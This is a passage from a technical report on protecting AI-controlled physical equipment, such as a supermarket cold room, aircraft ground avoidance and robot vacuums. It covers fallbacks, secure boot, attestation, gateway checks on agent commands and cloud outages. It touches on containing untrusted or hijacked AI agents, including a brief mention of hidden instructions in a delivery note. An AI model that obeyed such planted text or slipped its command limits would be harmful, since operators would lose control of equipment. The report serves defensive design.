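Suppose two thermometers read 4 and 10°C, and either could be false. The cautious monitor assumes 10°C and starts the compressor at full power. If the air is at 4°C, it reaches 0°C in about nine minutes, and vegetables may freeze. A fixed share of 0.40 would be a safer fallback because it does not depend on the disputed reading. With this setting, if it is 20°C outside and the seal is sound, air at 4°C stays there, and air at 10°C falls below 8°C after about 20 minutes.

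### Tests on aircraft and robots

The F-16's ground-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is probably the best-documented example in daily use. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and if that path comes too close to the ground, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

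Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out what pilots would regard as needless, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they set a standard that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98%, but that figure doesn't separate missed dangers from needless manoeuvres.

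The Robotarium, a laboratory where strangers can upload code to control small robots, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions. Its operators treat every program as unverified, so it is a practical example of containing untrusted controllers. The robots move slowly enough for a simple model to suffice, and a collision would damage only laboratory equipment.

Rates of needless switching on physical equipment are hard to find, partly because after a successful intervention, nobody can tell whether it was needed. *Standing Tall* (2025) tested a fall detector on a two-legged robot, and a recovery controller took over whenever the detector predicted a fall. The false alarm rate is unknown because the robot might have stayed up without help. Testing without the recovery controller would have revealed the rate but might have broken the robot. An operator could estimate the rate of needless switching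 by recording the commands that the fallback replaced and simulating their effects.

The harm from needless switching depends on what the fallback does. If a warm delivery raises the cold room to 7°C every morning, a monitor with a trigger at 6.7°C switches to the fallback 365 times a year without any fault. Each time, the fallback cools the room at full power for a few minutes, which the policy would probably have done anyway. But a delivery robot that stops for every doubtful obstacle may never finish its round. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks both that a command avoids a collision and that it leaves the whole task achievable, including its remaining checkpoints and budget.

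### When there is no safe state to fall back to

A fallback needs a safe state to bring the plant to. A car can often stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft, though an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low. *Physical AI* therefore gives a fallback a specified limit on how long it may take or last, and adds that the right fallback depends on the physical state. In the cold room, for example, full cooling is right at 8°C but harmful at 1°C.

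Some equipment has no setting that is safe without a measurement. The incubator in the radio-interference tests could harm an infant by heating too much or too little, so neither switching the heater off nor leaving it on is a safe state. A fallback for such a device needs either a nurse or a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

Two dangers can also require opposite actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone. In their example, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by flying into the zone. Similarly, a cold room's compressor may overheat while the food is warming. The designers have to decide beforehand whether the system should stop the compressor to protect it or keep it running to protect the food.

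Finally, the fallback may be too weak, even with perfect sensors. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who falsified nothing but used real phones to create extra traffic. The fallback could handle two additional connections per time step but not five, even though the monitor had accurate readings throughout and switched correctly. Someone could similarly overload the cold room's fallback by propping the door open. If this raised the leak from 0.02 to 0.08, the air would settle at 10°C even with the compressor running continuously. No command to the compressor would then keep the food below 8°C, so somebody would have to shut the door or move the food.

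## What can be protected on the device and at the edge?

A fallback doesn't help if an intruder can replace the software that runs it. Several protections make this harder, and a device uses them in a fixed order, from when it starts to when it accepts a command. Most depend on digital signatures, so they can protect the message, the model, the instruction and the command, which are four of the seven points on the loop. They do little to protect the other three, which are the air around the thermometer, the sensor's electronics and the data a policy learned from.

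### Secure boot and signed files

When a device starts, its chip first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. With secure boot, this program calculates a hash of the next piece of software and checks it against the manufacturer's signature. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software. If the hash matches, the chip runs that software, which checks the next piece in the same way. Otherwise, the device stops or loads a recovery version.

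*Empowering IoT Security* (Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues, 2026) compares six chips from a family that is common in smart plugs, bulbs and switches. The oldest, the ESP8266 from 2014, lacks secure boot, encryption of its stored software and dedicated circuits for cryptography, all of which the five later chips have. A manufacturer can add a signature check to the ESP8266's software, but an attacker who can rewrite that software can also remove the check.

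A device should also check the signature on every update before installing it, including updates to the model. A learned policy is often in a separate file from the firmware, the device's built-in software, so a gateway that checks only its firmware would still load a policy that sets the compressor share to 0.25 at 10°C. The signature should cover the alarm thresholds and calibration values too, because a calibration error of 6°C can do as much harm as a bad policy.

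Old software keeps its valid signature after somebody finds a flaw in it, so an attacker may be able to reinstall an older version. This happened in Lviv, where the older firmware lacked monitoring functions. To prevent this, the manufacturer can number its releases and have the device reject any release numbered lower than the highest it has installed. But this also stops an operator from restoring an earlier model after the current one is poisoned, unless the manufacturer signs the earlier model again under a new number.

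Secure boot shows that the device started with approved software. It doesn't prevent an intruder from exploiting a flaw in that software after startup, and it normally doesn't check settings. Accounts of the French attack describe altered settings but no altered firmware, so secure boot would have started those controllers as usual.

### Protected keys and attestation

A device proves its identity with a private key. If the key is in ordinary memory, anyone who copies the memory can impersonate the device. A protected key stays in a separate security chip or an isolated part of the processor, which produces signatures but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the device's software can still request signatures, but can't use the key elsewhere.

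An attacker with physical access to a device has more options. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) lists attacks that make a chip miscalculate by disturbing its power supply or exposing it to electromagnetic pulses, and others that infer secrets from its power use. Giving each device its own key limits the damage, because a key extracted from one device doesn't work on the others.

Attestation uses the protected key to show another computer, the verifier, which software the device is running. It has four steps:

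1. **Challenge:** the verifier sends the device a new random number.
2. **Measurement:** the device collects the hashes of its firmware and model files, usually recorded when it started.
3. **Signed reply:** the protected key signs the hashes and the random number together.
4. **Check:** the verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

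The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier reply. The measuring must happen in a part of the device that the attacker can't alter, or compromised software could report the approved hashes.

A device can pass attestation and still control the room badly. The policy from the first section that had learned only to run the compressor at 0.40 would leave the goods at 9.3°C once the door seal wore out. It would still pass attestation every time because its file is unchanged. Attestation also can't detect a pocket of cold air around the thermometer or radio interference. Protecting against interference requires shielding or other defences in the sensor.

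An operator could include important settings, such as the defrost temperature and the alarm thresholds, in the measurement. The verifier would then have detected the changes made in France. But someone would have to register every legitimate change, so this suits settings that rarely change. An hourly check may also be too slow to stop the defrost heater from warming the cold room past 20°C, which takes less than half an hour. It would mainly help the chain identify which shops to visit.

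### Authenticated commands and separate networks

An authenticated command carries the sender's signature or a similar code, plus a counter or timestamp that lets the controller detect replays. Suppose command 1,041 starts a defrost at three in the morning, and by noon the controller has reached command 1,052. If an attacker recorded command 1,041 and resends it at noon, the controller rejects it because its number is old.

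Zhan, Li and colleagues found three weaknesses in a smart home, where the message server accepted false senders, replayed messages, and direct commands to safety-critical channels. Authentication would address the first two. Fixing the third also requires a list of which sender may use which channel.

A command can be authentic and still be wrong, as with the ill-timed defrost. A hijacked agent still has a genuine key. An intruder who guesses an account password can also send authenticated commands, so account security matters as much as the cryptography.

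Network separation limits who can reach the device. The cold room's controller might accept connections only from the gateway, and the gateway only from the refrigeration contractor's VPN. The shop's tills, office computers and guest Wi-Fi would have no route to either. In France, this would have closed the direct route from the internet. It works with old controllers because a router or firewall enforces it. It doesn't stop an attack that arrives by a permitted route, such as the contractor's infected laptop or a delivery note with hidden instructions.

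### What fits on a small chip

Small devices have little room for a model. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) describes an attempt to put a 2.7 MB model on a board with about 2.1 MB of program storage. The model alone was about 0.6 MB too large, so trimming the rest of the software could not have made it fit. A language model with a billion parameters, at one byte each, would need nearly 500 times the board's storage.

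Much smaller models can still be useful. The first stage of *CITADEL* (2026), which detects radio jamming, has 1,362 parameters and takes up 6 to 7 KB on an ESP32-C6 chip. It typically produces a result in 9.4 or 16.7 milliseconds, depending on the software that runs it.

Power can be a tighter limit than storage. Ieropoulos and colleagues put an intrusion detector on an ESP32 board of the kind used in household sensors. The board drew 0.355 watts normally and 0.930 watts with the detector running. Running the detector continuously would cut a 24-hour battery life to about nine hours. The researchers therefore put a simple filter in front of the detector's model to catch obviously malformed packets, which brings the draw to 0.630 watts when the model isn't needed.

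More accurate intrusion detectors can be slower. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites tests on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small computer often used as a gateway. A tree-based detector was 95.11% accurate and took 22 milliseconds, while a neural network was 96.73% accurate and took 300 milliseconds.

Better design can reduce this overhead. Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *RepTC*, used a search algorithm to choose both the neural network and how much of each exchange it reads. They report 99.97% accuracy on the same dataset, with classification taking 0.63 to 18.59 milliseconds per exchange across three types of board. On the two smaller boards, each classification used at most 1.41 millijoules. At one exchange a second, that averages at most 1.4 milliwatts for the model's calculation, excluding traffic capture.

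### A detector on a Raspberry Pi

*A-THENA* (Panopoulos, Bartsioka et al., 2026) presents a detector that reads raw packets and their arrival times. The researchers ran it on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, which is more powerful than the chip in a typical sensor but small and cheap for a gateway. The model uses about 40 KB of storage and 3.25 MB of working memory. It classifies a 30-packet flow, or exchange between two devices, in 1.42 milliseconds. Conventional detectors first calculated 77 statistics about each flow, which alone took 664 milliseconds.

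Its accuracy was 100% on two public datasets and 93.83% on IoTID20, the dataset Nwokoye and colleagues used in their poisoning tests. On IoTID20 it raised no false alarms and missed 1.34% of attacks, so most of its errors probably came from mistaking one type of attack for another.

These scores come from recorded rather than live traffic. On the two datasets with perfect scores, the detector needed only the first packet of each flow, which suggests that the attacks there are easy to recognise. Panopoulos and colleagues note that the attacks differ strongly from normal traffic. In repeated tests on IoTID20, the detector flagged an average of 0.11% of normal flows. A gateway handling 10,000 normal flows a day would therefore get about 11 false alarms daily. The researchers have not yet tested the detector against attackers who deliberately change the timing of their packets.

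Live tests can reveal problems that recorded data can't. When Ieropoulos and colleagues flooded their board with traffic, the detector used so much processing time that the board stopped sending its own data. They solved this by giving the detector one of the chip's two cores, which is impossible on a single-core chip. Their neural network occupies 26 KB and has an F1 of 96%, compared with 99% for a larger decision tree. Both scores come from a 24-hour recording of one device, during which the researchers staged the attacks.

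As with the plant detectors, high accuracy can hide many missed attacks. In *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained one detector that was 93.5% accurate but caught only 46.7% of attacks. Changing how fast the model learned during training raised the share of attacks caught to 93.85%.

Even a good traffic detector might have missed the French attack. If an intruder logs in with the right password and changes a setting, the traffic can look much like a contractor's. Interference at the thermometer doesn't appear in the traffic.

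The response to an alarm also needs limits. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, proposes treating the detector's output only as a sign of risk. The gateway would take temporary, reversible steps, such as slowing a device's traffic, with stricter safeguards for critical devices. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements, but the caution seems sensible. If a false alarm made the gateway block the cold room's thermometer, the controller would lose its readings.

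### Checking commands at the gateway

A gateway can check each command before passing it on, whether the command comes from a person, a learned policy or a language-model agent. The strictest method is a fixed catalogue of permitted actions. The sender picks an action and fills in the values, and ordinary code checks them and builds the actual command. A catalogue for the cold room might contain three actions:

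| Permitted action | Range | Limit over time |
|---|---|---|
| Change the setpoint | 2 to 6°C | Up by at most 0.5°C an hour |
| Start a defrost | At most 10 minutes, with the heater off above 10°C | At most one every four hours |
| Change the compressor's share | 0 to 1 | At least five minutes between starts |

Alarm thresholds and the defrost temperature are not in the catalogue, so nobody can change them through the gateway. A technician would have to change them at the control panel in the shop.

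The setpoint range is the same as the agent's earlier limit, but the rate limit adds protection. Raising the setpoint from 4 to 6°C now takes four hours, which gives staff time to notice. The rate limit has a small drawback. If an agent lowers the setpoint to 2°C before a delivery, the room also takes four hours to return to 4°C, and the compressor runs at up to 0.45 instead of 0.40 during that time.

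Limits over time also catch commands that are harmless individually but not in sequence. A ten-minute defrost that begins at 4°C leaves the room at 6.9°C, even without the heater's warmth. A second defrost immediately afterwards leaves it at 9.3°C. Each command is within its range, so the gateway has to record when the last defrost took place.

The check works only if commands cannot reach the equipment any other way, so the controller should accept only commands authenticated with the gateway's key. An attacker who takes over the gateway can still bypass the check, which is why the most important limits belong on the equipment itself.

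### When language models propose and code decides

In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) used a catalogue of ten security measures to choose defences during an attack. The measures include blocking certain senders, dividing the network and allowing only outgoing connections. Some conflict, and each uses processing power, memory, energy and time.

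Language models in the cloud read a description of the attack and propose measures. Code on the gateway then picks the highest-scoring combination that has no conflicts and stays within the resource limits, and puts the measures in order. Another language model writes them up as a plan. The gateway acts only after the code has checked this plan and a further model has reviewed it. If the plan fails, the gateway uses a simple fallback, such as limiting the rate of traffic.

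The researchers tested the system on ten Raspberry Pi 4 computers with replayed traffic from Bot-IoT, a public collection of attacks. The system used the dataset's labels to identify which attack was under way, so the test did not include detection.

The code rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another. No conflicting plan took effect, but the fallback handled more than 99% of cases. Jamshidi and colleagues reasonably regard the rejections as proof that the limits work, but a gateway that always used the fallback would have behaved almost identically. The reasons they list, such as measures in the wrong order or too little capacity, account for only 22 rejections in the first run and 40 in the second, so about 96% remain unexplained.

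The final plan may also be unnecessary, because by then the code has already calculated a valid combination and its order, and could carry it out directly.

The system is also slow, taking a median of about 22 seconds per decision. In one example, it took 21.8 seconds to decide during a flood of 3,250 packets a second, and about 71,000 packets would have arrived in that time. A setpoint change in a cold room could wait that long, but the response to a flood probably needs a faster first step.

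The safety guarantee assumes that the catalogue, the list of conflicts and the code that chooses the measures are correct, and that the attacker can't alter them. Secure boot and signed files can help prevent tampering. Correctness depends on the people who wrote the list, because the code will accept a harmful combination they didn't mark as a conflict.

### Equipment that outlives its support

All these protections need maintenance, and many devices stay in use after the manufacturer has stopped providing it. That was true of most of the equipment affected in France, according to Danfoss. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to support most connected products sold in the EU. It takes effect in stages:

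| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design, support periods and updates |

The support period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. During this time, the manufacturer has to fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates without delay, generally free of charge. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

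A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

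The Act does little for equipment already installed. Its duties on design, support and updates cover products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, and older ones only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Spare parts are exempt if they replace identical parts and are made to the same specification, so a shop could still replace an old controller with another of the same type in 2029.

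The reporting duty does cover older products. If a manufacturer learned in October 2026 that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a ten-year-old controller, it had to report the flaw, but the Act did not require a fix. If the French attackers used only weak passwords and exposed settings pages, as Strubel testified, there may have been no flaw to report. The Act's requirement for secure default settings also applies only to new products.

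Owners of older equipment therefore have to protect it themselves. They can start with the measures that Preminger recommends, and add the date each device's support ends to the list showing who can reach it. They should also replace any weak or shared passwords. If a contractor needs remote access, the owner can open the VPN only for the visit.

A newer gateway in front of an old controller can authenticate users and check commands that the controller would accept from anyone. The controller must be reachable only through the gateway. Tolay describes such a gateway as a compensating control for devices that nobody can patch, but not as a substitute for secure devices.

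Owners should also keep a copy of the correct settings and regularly compare it with the settings on the controller. A separate thermometer with its own alarm costs little and would still work if somebody changed the controller's thresholds. If money for replacements is limited, equipment that can heat its contents or start a fire should probably be replaced first.

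## What can the cloud protect, and what does dependence on it cost?

A cloud service that receives data from all the shops can show whether a change in one shop's cold room is unusual or is happening in every shop that day. A gateway normally can't, because it has data from only one site. But a mistake or failure in the cloud service can expose or disable all the shops at once.

### Finding the odd room out

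When a thermometer reads 6°C low, the compressor's share falls from 0.40 to 0.25, and the operator can't tell from that room's data alone whether the cause is a false reading or a new door seal. A chain with 1,000 similar rooms can work out how rare such good insulation is. For each room, the cloud calculates an apparent leakage coefficient:

0.8 × d / (outside temperature − reading)

A normal room gives 0.8 × 0.40 / 16 = 0.020, and the room with the false reading gives 0.0125. Suppose the true coefficients are normally distributed with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.002. If the cloud flags every room below 0.014, it flags about 0.13% of the rooms with accurate thermometers, or one or two in the chain. It detects about 88% of thermometers that read 6°C low, but only about 8% of those that read 3°C low.

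These rates depend on the assumed spread, which a real chain would have to measure. A mixture of old and new rooms would widen the spread and weaken the comparison. The false alarms would be easy to clear, though, because insulation changes slowly. The same one or two rooms would be on the list every day, and somebody could check them once with a hand-held thermometer.

Comparing rooms also helps to distinguish changes that all the rooms share from false readings. On a public holiday, with the doors shut, every room's coefficient might fall from 0.020 to 0.016. In one room's data, this drop looks like a thermometer that reads 3.2°C low. If all 1,000 coefficients fall together, false readings are a much less likely explanation.

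Settings are even easier to compare than temperatures. If each shop legitimately changes its defrost settings twice a year, the chain should average about one change every four hours. Each shop's own records would show just one change, but twenty across the chain in one hour would be a strong warning of an attack like the one in France, unless the chain had planned them.

The method fails when most of the group is wrong in the same way. If a faulty update makes all 1,000 rooms too warm, none of them stands out.

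### A simulated copy of the room

The cloud can also run a simulated copy of each room, often called a digital twin. The copy uses the cold room's formula, the outdoor temperature and the compressor's share, but not the thermometer's readings. The residual tests described earlier start each prediction from the last reading, so a thermometer that reads 6°C low shifts the residual by only 0.12°C. By contrast, the copy shows 10°C when that thermometer shows 4°C, so the full 6°C error is easy to notice.

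However, errors in the model grow in the same proportion. If the true leakage coefficient is 0.016 and the copy uses 0.020, the copy shows 7.2°C for a room that is at 4°C. A simulated copy therefore makes a discrepancy easier to see but does not show what caused it.

The copy also needs accurate data on what the compressor is doing. In Claroty's demonstration, an attacker could stop the cooling and falsify the temperature at the same time. If the controller kept reporting a share of 0.40, the copy would stay at 4°C and match the false display. A separate electricity meter would show that the compressor was idle, and with that data the copy would reach 15.2°C after an hour.

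Testing on copies before an update can also reveal a faulty policy without spoiling any food. For example, a policy that has only learned to run at 0.40 would pass on copies with sound door seals but fail on those with worn ones.

### Releasing updates in stages

Simulation doesn't reveal every fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. In production, the chain might use a staged release, sending a new policy to ten rooms, then 100, then all 1,000, and checking the temperatures before each expansion.

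If the new policy fails in every room, trying it in ten first means that ten rooms get warm instead of 1,000. Rarer faults need a larger trial. If a fault appears in a given room on 1% of days, a three-day trial has about a 26% chance of revealing it with ten rooms and about a 95% chance with 100. A trial in January may still miss a fault that appears only in hot weather.

The gateway should keep the previous firmware version and return to it automatically if, for example, the air stays above 7°C for ten minutes after an update. This rule has to run on the gateway because a bad update may break the connection to the cloud. The gateway also uses a minimum version number to block old signed firmware. It should raise that number only after the new version's trial, because raising it at installation would block the return to the previous version.

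### One owner's key and about 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026, a mistake on the servers of the Chinese manufacturer DJI gave one customer access to other people's robot vacuums. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicates with DJI's servers. When the app he then wrote logged in with his own vacuum's token (a digital key), about 7,000 vacuums responded.

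The Verge first reported the story, and Digitpatrox reposted the report as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. On 10 February, Azdoufal showed a Verge reporter what he could reach. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. With DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, the total was over 10,000 devices. The reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. From that alone, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he soon had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

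Azdoufal says he could also steer the vacuums and use their cameras and microphones, and had tested this with a friend. The reporter could not confirm it on the colleague's vacuum because DJI had already blocked that access. The reporter did watch Azdoufal open the video from Azdoufal's own vacuum without entering its PIN. The evidence that data and floor plans were exposed is therefore stronger than the evidence that he could control thousands of machines.

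DJI's account changed. About half an hour before the demonstration, it told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw the previous week. It later said that it had found the flaw in an internal review in late January and that its first patch, released on 8 February, had not reached all its servers. A second patch on 10 February covered the rest, and by the next morning Azdoufal had lost access to every vacuum, including his own.

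DJI described the flaw as "a backend permission validation issue" that could theoretically have allowed access to live video. It attributed nearly all the activity it had identified to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI later reported in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found no evidence of misuse of user data. Both statements rely on the company's own investigation. Azdoufal doubts that DJI discovered the flaw by itself, and told The Verge that other weaknesses remained, including the one that let him bypass the PIN.

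DJI later agreed to pay him $30,000 for one of his discoveries without making clear which one, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is connecting, and authorisation determines what that person or device may do. Azdoufal's token was genuine, so authentication worked. The token was meant to prove that he owned one vacuum, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 (Fortune, 2026).

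The vacuums use MQTT, the messaging protocol also found in the smart home that Zhan, Li and colleagues tested. Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that devices exchange messages through a central server, the broker, which sorts them into channels called topics. Each customer should have access only to the topics of their own devices. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's broker did not restrict access to individual topics, so any customer with a valid login could read everyone's messages. Encryption did not prevent this, since it protected messages on their way to the broker, but the broker then delivered them to a customer who had logged in correctly.

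The remedy is to check every request against a list of who may use which device and refuse anything not on the list. In the cold room's system, a gateway's key would let it send readings and receive commands only for its own room. A refrigeration contractor's key would cover only the shops on its contract.

Authorising each device separately limits how many shops a leaked key exposes. Suppose each of the chain's 1,000 shops has a gateway with its own key, and each key has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is about 63%. Any leaked key would expose all 1,000 shops without authorisation for each device, but with it the expected number of exposed shops is about one a year.

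A server-side mistake affects so many customers because the same code checks all of them. An attacker also doesn't need to get past each home's router, since every vacuum keeps its own connection to the server open. A server-side repair reaches customers just as easily, so DJI's customers did not have to do anything, whereas the owner of an old refrigeration controller may need to call a technician. But the incomplete first patch shows that a company has to check each of its servers before it announces a repair.

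Storing data in one place also attracts attackers. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that intruders could use a central store of operational data to plan more precise physical damage. An intruder could learn from a chain's records, for example, which cold rooms are slowest to raise an alarm.

Certificates are limited evidence that a company has set permissions correctly. DJI's statement lists three for the Romo, including one for meeting the European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645. It doesn't give their dates, so they may not all predate the flaw. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* reports that the testing firm TÜV SÜD examined the Romo P2 and its app in 2026 and found only low-risk problems. DJI describes that as a test of the device and the app, but the February flaw was on the servers.

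### Beds that kept heating

The cloud can also cause harm by becoming unavailable. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a major cloud provider, cut off smart beds made by Eight Sleep. Some beds stayed at full heat, others got stuck in a sitting position, and one owner had to unplug hers, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* adds that the beds reportedly rely on a learned model in the cloud to regulate their temperature, and that they kept their previous settings when the connection failed.

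The next day, Eight Sleep began releasing an "outage mode" that lets its app communicate with the beds during an outage, as BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports. The company evidently could provide a fallback quickly, but customers had none when the outage happened.

Keeping the last command is a poor fallback for anything that heats or cools. Suppose the cloud set the cold room's compressor share directly. If the connection failed during a defrost, the share would stay at 0 and the room would keep warming. If it failed while the compressor was cooling a warm delivery at full power, the air would eventually approach −20°C. Keeping the last setpoint is much safer, because a local controller can still adjust the compressor to hold that temperature.

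Other failures caused less alarming problems:

- **Google Nest, May 2026:** users in the United States and parts of Europe could not adjust their thermostats remotely for several hours. Google's status page showed normal service throughout, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Nest Down*.
- **Russian smart homes, May 2026:** vacuums, kettles, pet feeders and sockets lost contact with their apps, probably because the authorities had blocked foreign cloud services. Sibnet's *Умная техника в России «съехала с катушек»* points out the danger of a socket that its owner can't switch off.
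- **Data-centre faults:** some smart-home users found that basic commands for lights, music and curtains stopped working, according to RIAMO's *«Оценивайте степень интеграции»*.

A manufacturer can also end the service permanently. The Tom's Guide article *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes* (2026) reports that Belkin closed the cloud service for many of its Wemo devices in January 2026. Devices that owners had already connected to Apple's HomeKit could still work locally.

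Most interruptions don't involve an attacker, so better security alone wouldn't prevent them. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a survey of large companies by the software maker Splunk, in which cybersecurity problems caused about 30% of downtime events, network and IT problems caused 43%, and application or infrastructure failures caused 24%.

### What should stay local

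An operator can compare how long an outage might last with how long the equipment can safely run without a new decision. A cold room at 4°C reaches 8°C after about 14 minutes without cooling, and the Nest disruption lasted hours. The whole loop from the thermometer to the compressor therefore has to work on site, along with the temperature limits and an alarm that staff can hear. Weather forecasts, comparisons between shops and retraining can wait until the connection returns.

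People also need a way to operate the equipment by hand. The security expert Sergey Belov told RIAMO that many smart locks still have a keyhole, so their owners can get in when the software or battery fails. He expects an outage to cause most households only minor trouble, such as curtains that don't open, but sees a more serious risk for people who control a country house's heating remotely.

Instructions from the cloud should expire. If an agent lowers the cold room's setpoint to 2°C for a delivery and then loses its connection, the gateway should restore the 4°C setpoint after a few hours. An expiry time also prevents a command held on a server during an outage from taking effect hours late.

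The best place for a decision depends on what it needs:

| | Deciding at the edge | Deciding in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often milliseconds for a small model | Adds a trip over the network, and large language models may take seconds |
| Model size | Limited by the device's memory and power | Room for very large models |
| Exposure | Attackers have to reach each device, though a script can do this if many share a weakness | One server error can expose every site |
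| Updating | Every device has to install the update | One change can reach every site, whether it is good or bad |
| When disconnected | Control continues | Control stops or stays at the last setting, unless there is a local fallback |

Edge control can still be too slow. Chigullapally and colleagues describe image-recognition models that may process pictures more slowly than a production line moves, so some products pass without inspection. In that case, a smaller model at the edge may be safer than a larger, more accurate one, whether the larger model runs at the edge or in the cloud.

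For the cold room, a reasonable division is to let the cloud propose a setpoint within the gateway's permitted range and let the gateway control the compressor by itself.

### What the agencies advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven partner agencies, support much of this in their guidance on AI in operational technology, published on 3 December 2025. The guidance, written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use.

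The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. When a system only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the usual process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution when AI controls equipment directly, because problems can grow before anyone notices. If AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors to create points where a person can step in.

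As with an agent's confirmation requests, a person can't approve every command, but could realistically approve a new policy or a change to the permitted range. The agencies also want staff to keep the skills to run equipment manually and to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, since a manager who looks only at the display would be a weak safeguard.

On failing safely, the guidance asks operators to:

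- provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for switching away from AI when its performance or safety falls too low
- maintain a record of a known good state, so that staff know when to restore a backup
- add AI failures to their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI system

The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out but the AI system has no permanent route back in. This would suit fleet comparison and simulated copies, which need only outgoing data, but not a cloud agent that changes setpoints. A chain could therefore get most of the cloud's protection without giving the cloud control of its compressors. Gateways could fetch signed updates themselves at fixed times, although a bad update could still reach them.

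According to the document's disclaimer, following it is voluntary, and it neither imposes requirements nor overrides existing legal duties. An operator can still make parts of it binding on suppliers through contracts. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether a product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and specifying when the operator may switch off the product's AI features.
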